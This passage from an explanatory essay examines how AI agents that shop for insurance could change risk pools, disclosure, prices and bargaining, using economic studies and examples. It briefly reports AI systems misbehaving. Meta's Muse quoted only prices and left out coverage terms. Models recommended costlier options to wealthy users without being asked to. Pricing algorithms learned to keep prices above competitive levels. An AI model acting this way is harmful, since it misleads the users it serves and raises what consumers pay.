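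Everyone in the data had to choose a plan when they joined, and some had to choose again because their plan closed. Saltzman and colleagues used those choices to separate inertia from a real preference for the old plan. They estimated that the average customer acted as if switching cost $2,324 a year, or 44% of the average premium. The figure was about $1,500 for adults under 35 and $3,700 for those aged 55 or over.

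In a simulation of the same market without inertia, average premiums fell by 13.2%, or $58 a month according to NBER's summary of the research, *Buyer Inertia and the Cost of Health Insurance*. Adverse selection got worse, as it had in Handel's simulation, and the gold and platinum tiers together lost about two percentage points of market share. But premiums fell by similar proportions in every tier. Even people who stayed in the most generous plans paid less, because insurers had to cut their profit margins to keep customers who were now willing to leave.

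Welfare rose by $902 per person a year. Buyers gained $488 and insurers lost $221. The government saved $489, because it subsidises nearly 90% of the exchange's members and pays larger subsidies when premiums are higher. In the $902 total, the researchers counted each dollar the government saved as $1.30, because collecting taxes has its own costs.

The number of people with cover fell by 3.1%. The model assumes that these people were right to leave. If some of them underestimated what insurance was worth to them, the true gain is smaller. The model also keeps the same insurers in the market and leaves out the common tactic of attracting new customers with a low price and raising it later.

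The result may matter well beyond California, because a few insurers dominate many American health insurance markets and this concentration is increasing (Gaynor and Starc, 2026). In those markets, buyers who are ready to leave could put pressure on prices that other buyers also pay.

### Why did the two simulations disagree?

Inertia was about as strong at Handel's firm as in California, so its strength can't explain the opposite results. Saltzman and colleagues examined two other possible explanations, market power and risk adjustment, by repeating their simulation without each and without both. The table shows the effect of ending inertia in each case, with welfare figures per person per year.

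| Market | Average premium | Welfare, if inertia is all error | Welfare, if inertia is all a real cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| California as it was | −13.2% | +$902 | −$204 |
| No risk adjustment | −10.9% | +$658 | −$328 |
| No market power | −0.9% | +$547 | −$568 |
| Neither | −2.9% | +$250 | −$709 |

Market power makes the biggest difference to premiums. If insurers already charge no more than their members cost, they have no excess profit to lose when customers become willing to leave. Handel's simulation resembled this case because its premiums followed each plan's claims. In that setting, better choices could worsen adverse selection without the benefit of lower insurer profits.

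Risk adjustment limits how much sorting raises the price of generous plans. In the simulations without market power, adverse selection between tiers added $15 a month to platinum premiums with risk adjustment and $67 without it. Average platinum premiums still fell either way, because many buyers also moved to cheaper plans within the tier.

Without risk adjustment, the combined market share of the generous gold and platinum plans fell from 10% to 1% while inertia was still in place. Ending inertia to improve people's choices could then do little further damage to those plans because they had almost no members left.

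Buyers gained between $408 and $488 a year in all four markets, but the effect on taxpayers varied far more. In the actual market, better choices saved the government $489 per person. In the market with neither market power nor risk adjustment, they cost the government $130 per person. An agent that measured only its user's savings would detect little difference between these markets.

These two factors don't fully explain the disagreement with Handel, since ending inertia raised welfare by $250 even without them. The gain can become a loss if some inertia reflects a real burden, such as the hours people spend comparing plans and filling in forms. Without the two factors, the gain disappears if about a quarter of inertia reflects such burdens, compared with more than 80% in the market as it was.

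Saltzman and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the inertia was error. Attachment to doctors doesn't seem to explain much of it, because the gain only fell from $902 to $871 when they left in place the inertia linked to a plan's network of doctors and hospitals. If paperwork explains much of the rest, an AI agent could do it for people, which is better than persuading them to put up with it.

The two markets also differed in their buyers, plans and subsidies. These differences may well explain the rest of the gap between California and Handel's firm, since changing only how cautious buyers were reversed the result in the simulations by Handel and colleagues.

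Maria Polyakova found in a 2016 study that inertia helped to keep adverse selection going in Medicare Part D, which covers older Americans' prescription drugs. Inertia protects a pool in which healthy and sick people are still mixed, but it can also stop them from mixing again once they have separated. Saltzman and colleagues put Polyakova's estimate of the cost of inertia at $400 to $600 per person a year, much less than in California, though Part D plans cover only drugs.

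### Help for people who have no insurance

The help described so far went to people choosing between plans. Helping people sign up for insurance can have the opposite effect on a pool, because the new members are often healthier than the existing ones.

A small change to an earlier example shows why. Five buyers had expected claims of $1,000 to $5,000, and all bought cover at $3,000 because Amy and Ben, the two healthiest, were unusually cautious. Amy would pay up to $3,200, so she gained only $200 from buying. Suppose signing up takes time and trouble that each person would pay $250 to avoid. Amy no longer buys, and the average claim rises to $3,500. Ben would pay no more than that even without the trouble, so he leaves too. At $4,000 Cleo drops out, and the price settles at $4,500 with only Dan and Eve covered. An agent that handled enrolment for all five would keep them all covered at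 $3,000.

Domurat, Menashe and Yin (2021), in *The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk*, varied the letters that California's health insurance exchange sent to 87,000 households from a group that seldom enrols. A reminder of the deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, or 16%, which implies that about 8% would have enrolled without one. The effect of personalised information about subsidies varied between households, which suggests that people had mistaken beliefs about the subsidies available to them.

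The letters also lowered average medical spending among the households that enrolled, so the people they prompted to enrol must have been healthier than those who would have enrolled anyway. Because this was a randomised experiment on real enrolment, it is stronger evidence about who joins than any of the simulations.

But the effect on the whole exchange was tiny. With a 1.3 percentage point increase in enrollment, 87,000 reminders would bring in about 1,100 extra households, and the exchange had well over a million members. These extra households made up about one in seven of the reminded households that enrolled, so if they cost a third less than the others, they would lower that group's average spending by less than 5%.

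Both studies concern the same exchange, but ending inertia reduced enrolment in Saltzman and colleagues' simulation, while the reminders increased it. The simulation removed people's attachment to their existing plan, which made it easier to leave, whereas the reminders reached people who needed to take a first step. An agent that both prompts people to enrol and helps them reconsider their plan could bring some healthy people into a pool and advise others to leave it. The net effect would depend on how many of each it served.

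### Who takes an algorithm's advice?

The brokers on the Medicare exchange had to run Picwell's tool for every customer, but people who choose a plan on their own can ignore such a tool, and most do. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial with older adults choosing Part D drug plans in late 2016.

One group saw a list of all available plans with an estimate of what each would cost them personally. Another saw the same list in the same order, with a score for each plan and the top three marked as recommended. The control group got only a reminder of the enrolment dates and links to public sources of help. Access to the version with recommendations raised the share of people who switched plans by 10 percentage points, or 36%. Both versions made people more likely to choose a plan that lowered their total spending on drugs,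 and the effect was somewhat stronger with the recommendations.

The score was a weighted average of facts already on the screen, so it gave people no new information about the plans. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that advice of this kind also changes how much people think each feature should matter. This could be a problem for an agent meant to follow its user's own attitude to risk, because a user who trusts the recommendation may adopt the attitude built into the score. Many users of the same tool may adopt the same one. The researchers also see a danger in the obvious alternative, learning from the choices of similar customers, because the tool would copy those customers' mistakes.

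The people who wanted advice weren't typical. The 36% increase implies that about 28% of the control group switched plans, while fewer than 10% of people in Part D usually switch in a year. Among participants offered the software, those who used it would have been at least 7 percentage points more likely to switch than those who didn't, even without its help. Bundorf and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to predict how strongly each person they had invited would respond to the software. The people with the largest predicted response were the least likely to sign up. In general, the software had larger effects on people of lower socio-economic status.

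So a voluntary tool may mostly help people who are already good at shopping for insurance. If confident, healthy buyers take its advice and move to plans with less coverage, the people who never asked for help could be left paying higher premiums, as four of the five buyers were when Amy left and they renewed out of habit. The trial didn't measure effects on premiums, so this is a possibility inferred from the other studies.

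### Language models haven't had this test yet

No published study appears to have measured what happens to an insurance pool when language models choose plans for its members. The closest work tests the models one question at a time. In the health insurance test by Mainali and colleagues, for example, the options had no premiums that could change with other people's choices.

*Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language* (2025) reports that models tested on insurance were weak at actuarial work, the calculation of risks and prices. Versions that could reason before answering did better on insurance theory and logic. *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?* points out that premiums, plan designs, out-of-pocket limits and subsidy terms change every year. A model that relies on last year's rules can recommend the wrong plan even if it has the user's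 preferences exactly right.

Mistakes like these affect other people unpredictably. A model that overestimated a healthy user's claims would keep that person in a generous plan and lower everyone else's premiums, while one that overlooked a subsidy might lead the same person to go without insurance. As models get better at forecasting, their effect on a pool should become more like that of Picwell's tool, particularly if they also treat all users as equally cautious.

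## What if the agent knows its user's risks better than the insurer does?

An AI agent with access to someone's email, medical records and fitness tracker may learn things about their risks that no insurer sees. It can keep this knowledge private and buy more cover if the risks look high, or less if they look low. Or, if they look low, it can send the insurer proof and ask for a discount. Both strategies serve the user, and both can raise the price for other customers.

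### Information that arrives too early

People can share a risk only while they don't know which of them will suffer the loss. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gives an example in which a community as a whole should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone in advance what will happen, because the news makes the community no richer.

Forecasting people's losses can harm them by preventing them from insuring. Take a large group of people like the one in the earlier examples, who had a 10% chance of an $8,400 bill and was $324 better off with full cover at $840. Suppose that before anyone buys cover, everyone, including the insurer, learns from a perfect forecast who will get the bill. The unlucky tenth can't buy cover for less than $8,400, and the others don't need any. So until the forecast arrives, each person faces a 10% chance of having to pay $8,400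 themselves. Each is therefore $324 worse off than with full cover, and the forecast doesn't reduce anyone's bill.

A weaker forecast does far less damage. If it only sorts people into two equal groups with chances of 5% and 15%, they can still buy full cover, at $420 or $1,260, and the loss is about $5 per person. Today's forecasts of medical spending are much closer to the weak kind. Picwell's tool explained only about 7% of the variation. The example also assumes that nobody can act on the forecast. Someone who learns early about a heart problem may be able to get it treated, which could be worth far more than $324.

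### What carriers of the Huntington's mutation did

For a few diseases, a genetic test can predict almost perfectly who will become ill. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between ages 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a test available since 1993 shows whether they do. Most patients eventually spend time in a nursing home, so a carrier has a strong reason to buy long-term care insurance.

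*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) uses a study that followed about 1,000 people with a family risk of Huntington's disease. None had taken the genetic test when they joined, and about a tenth took it later. Insurers' application forms asked whether people had been diagnosed with the disease, but not about genetic risks or their parents' health. A carrier without symptoms could therefore pay the ordinary price without lying.

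| Group | Expected payout per $1 of premium | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|---|
| General population | $0.82 | 9.9% |
| At risk, not tested | $2.40 | 24.8% |
| Tested, carry the mutation | almost $4 | 49.2% |
| Tested, don't carry it | about $0.82 | 18.8% |

The comparison between the two tested groups is the most convincing, because chance decides which children inherit the mutation, but it also has the least data. The two figures come from 71 and 32 survey responses by at most 67 people, and the researchers had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from what people said about their own risk. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences, the gap was only on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

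About half the known carriers did not buy a policy that would return almost four times what they paid. Oster and colleagues suggest that some expected Medicaid to pay for their care and that others thought, probably wrongly, that insurers would turn them down. A competent agent would correct that mistake. Most of these carriers had to work this out for themselves, so agents' users may respond more strongly to the same news than they did.

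Huntington's affects only about 1 in 10,000 people, too few to disturb the market. To see what would happen if more people knew they were high-risk, the researchers modeled a single insurer that sells one policy at one price. While few customers know they are high-risk, the insurer sells to everyone and raises its price slightly as their number grows. Once they exceed about 2.5% of the population, it makes more money by selling only to them. Only high-risk people would pay more than $1,700 a year, and some of them would pay up to $6,500. The exact threshold is speculative, and it rises to 5% under another plausible assumption about demand. The finding that the change would be abrupt, with little warning from prices, seems more robust. In 2009, genetic tests could have identified only about 0.1% of the population as high-risk in this sense.

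In the model, keeping genetic results from insurers benefits buyers as a whole below the threshold, although low-risk buyers pay for it. Above the threshold, revealing the results would let low-risk people buy insurance again without hurting high-risk people, who already pay the full price of their risk. A permanent ban on insurers' use of genetic tests could therefore start out helpful and become harmful. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts health insurers but doesn't cover long-term care insurance, and some states have added their own limits. Such a ban binds only the insurer, so the customer's agent can still read the test result and decide how much cover to buy.

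### What can an agent work out?

An agent may not need a test result to learn about its user's risks. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the profiles and emails of 32 invented users, then made the same requests for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes on behalf of each user. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, though nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap in health insurance, at $284 a month.

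Hiding one fact from the agent often didn't help. When the researchers blocked access to employment details, Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap grew to $317, because the model still had access to the user's finances. Blocking the financial details removed most of the gap. But when the models had only an inbox, many inferred which users were rich. After opening just two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended wealthy users flights that cost $248 more.

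Models also tended to recommend plans with lower deductibles to wealthier users, which is backwards if the aim is to protect people from bills they can't afford. On the square-root curve, the risk margin for the same $8,400 risk falls from $324 for someone with $10,000 to about $17 for someone with $100,000. Wealthy people may want generous plans for other reasons. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test whether models can forecast next year's medical claims, which is much harder than inferring wealth from a letter about a pension.

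The insurer may have the better forecast. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses a market in which a customer knows a private fact and the insurer knows how that fact relates to the rest of their risk. For example, a customer may know how badly they sleep, while only the insurer knows what poor sleep implies about future claims. The insurer would like to sort its customers by offering finely tuned contracts, but those contracts can reveal what it has learned. In the model, the insurer sometimes profits most by disclosing everything and sometimes by obscuring its statistics so thoroughly that the customer's private fact becomes worthless to the customer. An agent with its user's complete medical history but no claims data to compare it with would be at the same disadvantage.

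### How good news makes silence look bad

When an agent proves that its user is low-risk, the insurer also learns something about everyone who offers no proof. Take the five buyers with expected claims of $1,000 to $5,000. Suppose that cover is compulsory, as car insurance is in most American states, and that proof of a person's expected claims is free and impossible to fake. Buyers who offer no proof each pay the average cost of their group.

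1. At first everyone is silent and pays $3,000. Amy's agent proves that her expected claims are $1,000, and her price falls to that.
2. The silent group now averages $3,500. Ben's agent proves that his are $2,000.
3. The average rises to $4,000, so Cleo's agent proves that hers are $3,000.
4. Only Dan and Eve are left, at $4,500. Dan's agent proves that his are $4,000.
5. Eve has revealed nothing, but she is the only one still silent, so the insurer charges her $5,000.

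Economists call this unravelling and usually trace the argument to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. Eve still has the right to keep her records private, but using it no longer protects her from a higher premium.

Disclosure usually takes time, effort or some loss of privacy. If that burden is equivalent to $600 a person, Amy, Ben and Cleo still disclose, but Dan would save only $500, so he stays silent, as does Eve. The three who disclose bear a combined burden of $1,800, while the group's expected claims are still $15,000. Cleo does worst of the three because she gives up her privacy and still pays the $3,000 premium she started with. Her agent advised her correctly, because by then she would have paid $4,000 if she had stayed silent.

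### Why most drivers kept quiet

Car insurers have offered this bargain for years. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

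The device's scores predicted claims well. In the six months after monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth of drivers made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth made about 40% more. Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up for monitoring, as expected from the unravelling argument.

But the market didn't unravel. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring, and the insurer didn't raise prices for the rest. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring enough to need an expected gain of $93 before agreeing to it. Competition also protected people who declined, since they could go to another insurer if theirs charged them more for declining. In a simulation where the insurer set its most profitable prices, it would have raised premiums by only 2.7% for unmonitored drivers, while offering a 22.1% discount to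 those who joined.

A personal agent could weaken both of these protections or strengthen one of them. It could take over the paperwork of sharing data, which would lower the $93 and lead more people to share. It could also look for better offers from other insurers. The average driver in the study gave up about $284 a year by not taking one, and an insurer that penalised drivers for not sharing data would lose customers faster if agents were ready to switch them to a competitor. Switching helps these drivers only while some insurers don't ask for data. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that nine of the ten largest American car insurers now offer monitoring, and that a few smaller companies have required it.

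*Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) describes how General Motors sold its customers' driving data, without their consent, to two data brokers, who turned it into risk scores for insurers. Insurers refused to cover many customers or charged them more. General Motors later reached a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that bars it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

Monitoring also made people drive more safely, which disclosure alone can't do. Drivers made about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car than they made afterwards. The volunteers may have been the drivers most able to improve, so a compulsory programme might have a smaller effect. Still, safer driving accounted for 64% of the programme's estimated benefit of $13.30 per driver a year. Much of the other money that changed hands simply moved between insurers, as this one won safe drivers from its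 rivals.

### When prevention attracts expensive customers

If a forecast can be used to prevent losses as well as predict them, it seems everyone should gain. For this reason, the economist Justin Sydnor argues in *The Crystal Ball Paradox*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, that insurers should use new technology for prevention instead of competing to pick out the customers least likely to claim. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) shows that a competitive market may not reward insurers for doing so, because a good prevention package can attract the people most likely to need it.

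In a hypothetical health plan, half the members have expected claims of $2,000 and the other half have diabetes and expected claims of $8,000, so the plan breaks even at a premium of $5,000. It adds a diabetes programme that costs $300 for each diabetic member and prevents $1,000 of claims. With the same members, the average cost would fall to $4,650. But because of the programme, agents across the market move their diabetic users to the plan, until 60% of its members have diabetes and the average cost is $5,180. At the $5,000 premium, the insurer now loses $180 per member, even though the programme saves it $700 on each diabetic member.

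Chan describes this as a trilemma, with three ways out that each have a price:

- Plans can weaken prevention, for example by dropping the diabetes programme. This discourages costly enrollees but leaves avoidable illness.
- They can abandon separation, which means giving up on having high-risk and low-risk people choose different plans. Low-risk people then help pay for the others and have a reason to leave.
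- They can subsidise high-risk enrolment, so that a plan no longer loses money when diabetic patients join. Someone has to fund the subsidy.

In Chan's model, adverse selection discourages prevention only when high-risk people value it more than others do, so the conflict doesn't arise with every kind of prevention. Broader cover can encourage prevention, because an insurer that pays more of the bills keeps more of the savings from lower claims. The driving monitor, for example, reduced accidents and appealed most to safe drivers, so the insurer had no reason to make it worse.

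A loyal agent can worsen the conflict in health insurance. If it detects early signs of diabetes in a user's records, it should choose the plan with the best diabetes programme, which gives that plan a stronger incentive to cut the programme. If it does, other patients lose the programme too. Chan points out that when people can't buy the missing services themselves, society as a whole suffers more avoidable losses, not just different premiums.

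Subsidies can also backfire if the government calculates them badly. A second paper by Chan, *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals* (2026), argues that recalculating these payments every year can act as a tax on prevention, because a plan that keeps a member from getting sicker this year may receive less for that member next year.

### Are low-risk people overpaying?

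The obvious argument for disclosure is that Amy shouldn't have to pay $3,000 for cover that costs $1,000 to provide. The argument is stronger when buying is voluntary, because without disclosure she may end up with no insurance. In the original five-person example, everyone had a risk margin of $800, and only Dan and Eve stayed in the pool, at a premium of $4,500. The table compares that outcome with free disclosure by all five.

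| | Gain if agents stay silent | Gain if agents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | $0 | $800 |
| Ben | $0 | $800 |
| Cleo | $0 | $800 |
| Dan | $300 | $800 |
| Eve | $1,300 | $800 |
| Total | $1,600 | $4,000 |

Disclosure brings three people back into the market, and only Eve is worse off. If agents are already using private knowledge to leave the pool, letting them share it with the insurer may be better than having them keep it private.

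But the total was also $4,000 when all five stayed in the pool at $3,000, and Eve gained $2,800 then. Whether Amy was overpaying at that price depends on whether she already knew she was healthy when she bought the policy. If she did, $2,000 of her premium went to other people. If she had bought it before knowing whether she would be healthy or like Eve, the same $2,000 would have paid for protection against being like Eve. Disclosure removes that protection, just as the perfect forecast did in the $8,400 bill example.

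This objection is strongest for risks like Huntington's disease, which are large, lifelong and unrelated to how a person behaves. It is much weaker for driving, because a careful driver who pays for other people's speeding is not buying protection against bad luck in any ordinary sense, and the drivers who agreed to monitoring had fewer accidents while it lasted. Most health risks fall between the two, and an agent that reads a user's medical records often won't be able to tell how much of a risk came from luck and how much from choice.

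## What would change if most people delegated to AI agents?

One agent that finds its user a better deal hardly changes a market, but if millions do, sellers have to set their prices and terms with agents in mind. Those prices and terms also apply to people who don't have an agent.

### AI agents in the insurance market

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. Most of what people need from it is free, so cost shouldn't keep many Americans from using it.

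Two weeks later Insurify, a website that compares insurance quotes, blocked Muse. Hemenway (2026), in *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse*, reports that Insurify objected because Muse gave only the prices of the quotes it collected and left out details such as limits, deductibles, discounts and eligibility rules. Insurify said it would hold any agent to the same standard and offered to work with Meta on a connection that met it. Insurify has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its own site, but its objection is still a good one, because if agents compare policies by price alone, an insurer can win customers by covering less without shoppers noticing.

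Other companies welcomed agents. Neptune, a flood insurer, encouraged people to ask Muse about its policies (Beinsure, *Neptune Insurance brings flood insurance shopping to AI agents*, 2026). In late October, the home insurer Kin set up its website so that ChatGPT could get quotes for homeowners (Recamara, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*, 2026). By 3 December, Insurify and another marketplace, The Zebra, had opened to personal agents, with conditions. The company Buddy was testing a service that lets agents get a quote, take out a policy and pay for it (PYMNTS, *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms*, 2026).

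Figures on actual use mostly cover chatbots and comparison tools, not agents that act alone. JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers’ Auto and Home Insurance* (2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 29% of American car and home insurance customers had used AI to research policies, get quotes, manage their accounts or check their cover before a claim. Of those who used it for research, 37% changed their policy as a result, and 42% of those who used it to shop bought a policy. Some of those buyers would surely have bought one anyway, since they were already looking.

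Other figures vary with the question asked. JD Power (2026) reports that about a third of car insurance shoppers compare cover with AI, and that they are more likely to switch. But a JD Power survey from early 2026 found that only 11% of customers had used a chatbot or virtual assistant while shopping for insurance. Insurify reports that 5.7% of its new customers in the first half of 2026 had discovered it through ChatGPT and other AI conversations, up from 0.15% a year earlier. None of these figures measures how many policies agents chose and bought for their users, so most of what follows comes from theory and simulation.

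### People who don't have an agent

Sellers often advertise a low price and make their money from fees that careful customers avoid. Suppose a fee brings in $10 per customer, and agents help half the customers avoid it. The seller loses $5 per customer on average and has to raise its price by $5 to recover the loss. Customers with an agent are $5 better off, and customers without one pay $5 more.

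*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this prediction in a simulated car rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six competing sellers. The daily rate started at about $70, which was $10 below the seller's cost, so sellers relied on two fees. They charged up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, which renters could avoid only by stopping at a pump. They also charged up to $12 for extras that the booking form selected by default, which an assistant could cancel online.

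Huang and Xiao gave half the renters an assistant. In some versions it only gave advice, and in others it could also cancel the extras once the renter approved its plan. Huang and Xiao also tracked spending by another tenth of the renters, who never got an assistant. They ran each market with and without assistants, and with sellers who either could or couldn't change their prices and fees. Comparing these versions separates the direct effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

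Renters without assistants usually knew about the extras but didn't act in time. They read the terms on 82.5% of days, yet cancelled the extras before the deadline on only 36% of rentals. That rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel and 93% with one that only gave advice. On about one day in six, renters without assistants also didn't book a car and spent $120 on taxis instead. This almost never happened with an assistant.

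While sellers kept their prices fixed, assistants that could cancel the extras saved their users $13.70 a day. Once sellers responded, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from cheaper bills and $3.70 from having a car. Huang and Xiao had also made a forecast with a simpler simulation, which replaced the models with fixed rules based on their measured behaviour. The table compares that forecast with the results from thirty markets.

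| Change per renter per day | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with an assistant, first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
| Saving with an assistant, after sellers responded | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rental rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Extra spending by people who never had an assistant | $3.60 | $0.40 |

The extra $0.40 is too small to distinguish from zero. Sellers raised the daily rate but also cut their fees, and those cuts applied to everyone, so people without assistants avoided most of the predicted cost. The share of rentals on which they paid for the extras was 30 percentage points lower.

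There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. In the first ten markets, unassisted renters paid $1.71 more, with a margin of error of $1.61, and the average fell only when twenty more markets were added. The simulated renters also read far more than real people do. Field research has found that only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement, and a seller gains more from a hidden fee when hardly anyone looks for it. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read the terms, the estimated cost to unassisted renters rose to $5.60 a day, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

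Sellers can also make an assistant nearly useless. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled at most 13% of rentals in time. A marketplace can do much the same by blocking agents.

The car rental result is hard to apply to insurance because an insurer's costs depend on who its customers are, while renting out a car costs about the same whoever drives it. In the earlier five-person pool, when Amy's agent told her to leave and the other four renewed out of habit, each of them paid $500 more. No cut in fees offset the increase, because the price rose to cover their own claims. The simulation doesn't include this effect, so it can't show whether people without agents would be safe in an insurance pool.

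People with weaker agents may lose out to people with better ones. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. People with a more capable model got better deals, and people with a weaker one generally didn't notice that they were doing worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites other bargaining experiments that also found large differences between models. Competition may not close this gap, because customers who don't know that their agent is getting them worse deals have no reason to replace it.

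### Choosing an agent's goals before it bargains

Hadfield and Koh describe bargaining between AI agents as a two-stage preference selection game in which users first choose what their agents will want, and then the agents negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain by delegating bargaining to someone with different incentives, and later work suggests choosing a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. People can change what a human negotiator wants only to a limited extent, but they can set an AI agent's goals much more easily.

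This gives cautious users a reason not to want an agent that matches them. Suppose two agents are splitting $100, and both users get nothing if they fail to agree. A standard theory of bargaining, by the mathematician John Nash, predicts the split that gives the highest product of the two sides' utilities. If one user values every dollar equally and the other has the square-root utility from the earlier examples, the cautious user gets the amount x that maximises

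√x × (100 − x)

This gives the cautious user $33.33, less than the other person, because they would give up more to avoid walking away with nothing. If they tell their agent to value every dollar equally instead, the predicted split is $50 each, so an agent that perfectly matched their attitude to risk would cost them almost $17.

So far, money has only moved from one user to the other. But if both users make their agents tougher and the agents can't agree, both lose the gain they would have shared. Suppose a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so a sale creates a gain of $1,000. Each user can choose a flexible agent or a stubborn one that refuses to take less than $800 of the gain. The table shows how much the buyer and the seller gain in each case.

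| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | $500 and $500 | $200 and $800 |
| Buyer's agent is stubborn | $800 and $200 | $0 and $0 |

Each user would like to be the only one with a stubborn agent. If they can't agree on who will give way, one equilibrium is for each to pick a stubborn agent 60% of the time. Either kind of agent then earns its user $320 on average, so neither user can do better by switching. But in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) both agents are stubborn, and a sale that would have left both users better off falls through.

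Hadfield and Koh present this loss as a danger, not an observed effect. Users might avoid it if agents can read each other's code, because a user could then choose an agent that is flexible only with agents built the same way. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs of this kind can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by betraying the other. But open code could also make things worse, because a stubborn agent gains the most when its opponent can see that it will never give way.

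Agents that cooperate too well with each other can harm other people. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. The sellers avoid losing money by undercutting each other, but their customers pay more.

Competition can also push cautious people into taking risks, even when their agents never bargain. Clatterbuck and colleagues compared these people to cautious drivers who have to keep up with fast traffic. Suppose most people looking for a flat have an agent that pays a deposit within a minute of seeing an advert. Someone whose agent waits for a viewing will keep losing flats. Eventually they may tell their agent to pay before a viewing too, and anyone who later studies their choices could easily mistake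 them for someone who doesn't mind risk.

### When many users share one model

An insurance pool works because one member's bad year usually has little to do with anyone else's. Suppose a pool has n members, each member's loss has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two members' losses is ρ. The variance of the pool's average loss is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the pool grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. With 10,000 members and a σ of $10,000, the standard deviation of the average loss is $100 if losses are unrelated. If ρ is just 0.01, it rises to about $1,005, the same as in a pool of 99 members with unrelated losses, and adding members can never bring it below $1,000.

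People who share an AI model could lose money at the same time if the model has a flaw that affects them all, such as a mistake about which houses are likely to flood or a security hole that lets thieves into their accounts. Sharing a model doesn't make people fall ill at the same time.

Even a rare flaw can produce a correlation of about this size. Suppose each user normally has a 1% chance per year of losing $96,000. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in the shared model raises everyone's risk to 11%. This gives a ρ of about 0.009. An insurer that charged each of the 10,000 users the average cost of $1,056 would collect about $10.6 million a year. Claims would be about $9.6 million in an ordinary year and about $106 million in a year with the flaw. The insurer could look sound for decades before such a year. Some insurers already exclude losses caused by AI.

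Spreading users across several models helps only if the models fail independently. If a quarter of the pool used each of four models with unrelated flaws, the standard deviation in the first example would fall from $1,005 to about $510. If all four had learned the same mistake from the same training data, it would stay at $1,005.

Current models have similar attitudes to risk, and those that Sun and colleagues tested varied less than people did. Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested had identical certainty equivalents when choosing for themselves, although the models differed more when choosing for a human. But two equally cautious models can still make different mistakes, so we can't estimate ρ from these studies.

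Huang and Xiao's rental market shows more directly what happens when competitors rely on one model. The same model decided separately for each of the six sellers. When Huang and Xiao switched all six to another model and changed nothing else, the sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. In a real market, an update to a popular model could change many companies' behavior on the same day.

Shared mistakes can also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes by AI buyers leave prices intact if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If thousands of people misjudge a kind of insurance cover at random, those who overvalue it roughly cancel out those who undervalue it. If one popular AI model undervalues it for everyone, demand falls and insurers may stop offering cover that people want. But Hadfield and Koh also cite an economic model in which distorted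 AI choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Insurance pools are more sensitive than this, because even mistakes that cancel out on average affect who buys, as in the simulations by Handel and colleagues. If everyone used the same accurate model, it could therefore break up a pool that had survived only because people made many different mistakes. The brokers' tool on the Medicare exchange had a mild effect of this kind.

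### Could agents bargain over the harm?

Widespread delegation could also have benefits. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could greatly lower the cost of finding someone to deal with, negotiating and making a contract. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could settle many externalities among themselves. In practice, bargaining takes time and can be awkward, so people put up with most small externalities.

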